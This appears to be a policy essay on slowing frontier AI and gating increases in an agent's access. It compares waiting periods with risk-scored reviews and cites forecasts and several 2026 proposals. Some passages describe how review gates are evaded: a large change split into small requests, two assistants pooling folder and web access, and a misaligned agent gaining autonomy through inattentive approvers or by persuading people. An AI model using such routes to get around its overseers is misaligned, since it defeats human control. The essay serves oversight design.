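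The team should not make this choice itself, because it could raise the limit after each inconvenient review, and the limit would then gradually increase just as the access did. Changing the points is also easier than changing the system. Nuclear operators face a similar restriction when they want to use a new method for calculating risk.

### What waiting adds

A simpler proposal is to make developers wait before they extend a system's access. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, includes such a waiting period in his outline for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). To prevent models from building their own successors without human understanding, he suggests that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after a much more capable model appears before using it to improve future models. A government agency could lengthen the period.

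Anthropic has adopted a much shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on improving the capabilities of later models, according to the commitment quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). Häggström considers this hopelessly inadequate. He calculates that even if six more generations of models remained before people lost control, the six waits would total only 84 days.

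Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates the effects with a forecasting model. The estimates are all medians with wide uncertainty.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, applied throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

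These delays may be valuable, but a waiting period does not require anyone to check anything. If the housing institute had waited 14 days before each of its seven additions, it would have spent 98 days waiting and ended up with the same assistant. On the fifteenth day after training, a developer may use its new model for research whether or not anyone has checked what else that model can reach. The waiting period also restarts with every model, so it doesn't address access that has accumulated over several generations.

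Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei said this helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). This is some evidence that pausing is useful, though it comes from a longer delay of a different kind, and a count of issues doesn't show how serious they were. In Lifland's model, the same six weeks delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which suggests that a delay's length is a poor measure of its value.

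The advantage of a fixed wait over a review is that it depends much less on judgment. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe, so auditors would rely on unprincipled judgments while under pressure to approve. Westover prefers measures such as a six-month ban on using new models for AI research. This argument is strong for the most capable models but applies less to the housing institute, where the officer can run tests to settle many of the important questions, such as whether a session can open both the folder and the web.

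The two methods are also easy to combine. A rule could require a developer to wait until the fixed period had ended and the review was complete. The fixed period would limit the pressure to hurry, and people would use the time to carry out the review.

### Cost, and ways around the count

The most obvious objection to a gate is that it takes time. If a full review takes two weeks, the institute spends four weeks on full reviews over eighteen months, plus a few hours on lapsed premises. Full reviews of all seven requests would have taken fourteen weeks. A running total is a compromise between reviewing everything and reviewing nothing after the first version.

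There is little evidence on what a review would cost. In Zhou's tests with chains of 5 to 20 agents, the automatic checks added less than 0.02% to the running time, so software can monitor a tool list with almost no slowdown. The main expense, however, is the officer's two weeks of work. Anthropic's April freeze on its training environments is better evidence that a broad review finds faults, but nobody has published what that month cost or what harm it prevented, so we can't tell whether it was worth the money.

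A team might also try to avoid a review by splitting a large change into small ones. If it divides a 6-point change into six 1-point requests, each would pass a rule that applies only to single requests, but the running total would still reach 6. Splitting doesn't help the team avoid a review as long as the pieces' scores add up to at least the score of the whole change.

Bundling is harder to handle because a single request for computer use can replace many others. The officer can reduce this problem by scoring each kind of action a tool allows, as *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* would suggest, so that computer use counts as email, forms and file access together.

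A team could also divide the access between two assistants that exchange messages, with one reading the private folder and the other browsing the web. Zhou's system checks each agent's certificate separately, which prevents two agents from pooling their permissions to open something that neither may open alone. But both assistants here would have valid certificates, and together they would have the lethal trifecta. The register should therefore treat assistants that can pass text to each other as one system. This follows from how the attack works, but it could make a large company's register very hard to maintain.

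### Rivals and outsiders

Developers often object that their rivals won't wait. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, reply that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have less capable models to learn from and less to steal. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei answers that the United States has other ways to restrain China and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. Both replies are plausible, but they rest on forecasts and judgments about China rather than on any case in which a country slowed down and saw how its rivals responded.

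They also don't help one American company that competes with another. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days for everyone, and Anthropic adopted 14 on its own. The Straits Times attributes the gap to competition and pressure from investors. Häggström thinks a company that may be on course to destroy the world should delay regardless of what its competitors do. His moral argument has force, but the gap between 14 and 60 days is some evidence that companies weaken voluntary limits when their rivals don't share them.

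The objection is weaker for most gates on access. The housing institute isn't in a race, and separating its folder from the web does not slow anyone's research. Even a large developer can review what an agent is allowed to access while other work continues.

Outsiders can also add tools after the developer's review, which is harder to address. Sharkey and colleagues propose that evaluators assess in advance what a system could do if users connected it to new software, and that developers publish a model's weights only if they can show that doing so is safe. Services could also check the agents that connect to them. Under Zhou's scheme, a service could refuse any agent whose tool list had changed since its last authorization, whoever had changed it.

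Zhou reports that a prototype of the system detected all seven attack scenarios, with no false alarms, in one set of the designer's own tests. The method works only if services require certificates. If someone installs an open-source agent and lets it use a browser that is already logged in to a bank, the bank may take the agent for an ordinary customer. Shavit and colleagues point out that an agent that can send email could also get around a limit by persuading someone else to do what it is not allowed to do itself.

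### Gates that become routine

Review gates can become ineffective even when everyone follows the rules. Westover expects safety cases to become a stamp of approval for companies that continue dangerously, and warns that auditors might treat some companies more leniently than others. NASA's formal launch reviews did not stop the gradual decline in safety standards before the *Challenger* disaster.

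Feng and colleagues note that a disengaged user may approve risky actions, and that a misaligned agent could exploit this to gain more autonomy gradually. They add that an agent that can earn money after a single easy approval is about as risky as one that needs no approval. An officer who signs whatever the team sends her would offer no more protection than that easy approval.

One reply is to ask people to make fewer decisions. Anthropic's August experiment gives this some support, but approving prompts in a coding session is different work from conducting two long reviews in eighteen months. Fewer reviews might keep the officer attentive or leave her out of practice.

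Shavit and colleagues raise minimum review times as a possible safeguard, but only as an open question. A minimum time prevents instant approval but can't ensure that the officer reads the request. Testing the approval gate would be more informative. Once a year, someone outside the team could submit a request that looks ordinary but completes a dangerous combination, much as Anthropic planted dangerous commands among the prompts. If the officer approves it, the institute learns from an invented interview, rather than a real tenant's, that its gate has stopped working. No one has yet tested whether this method would work as well for reviewing a whole system.
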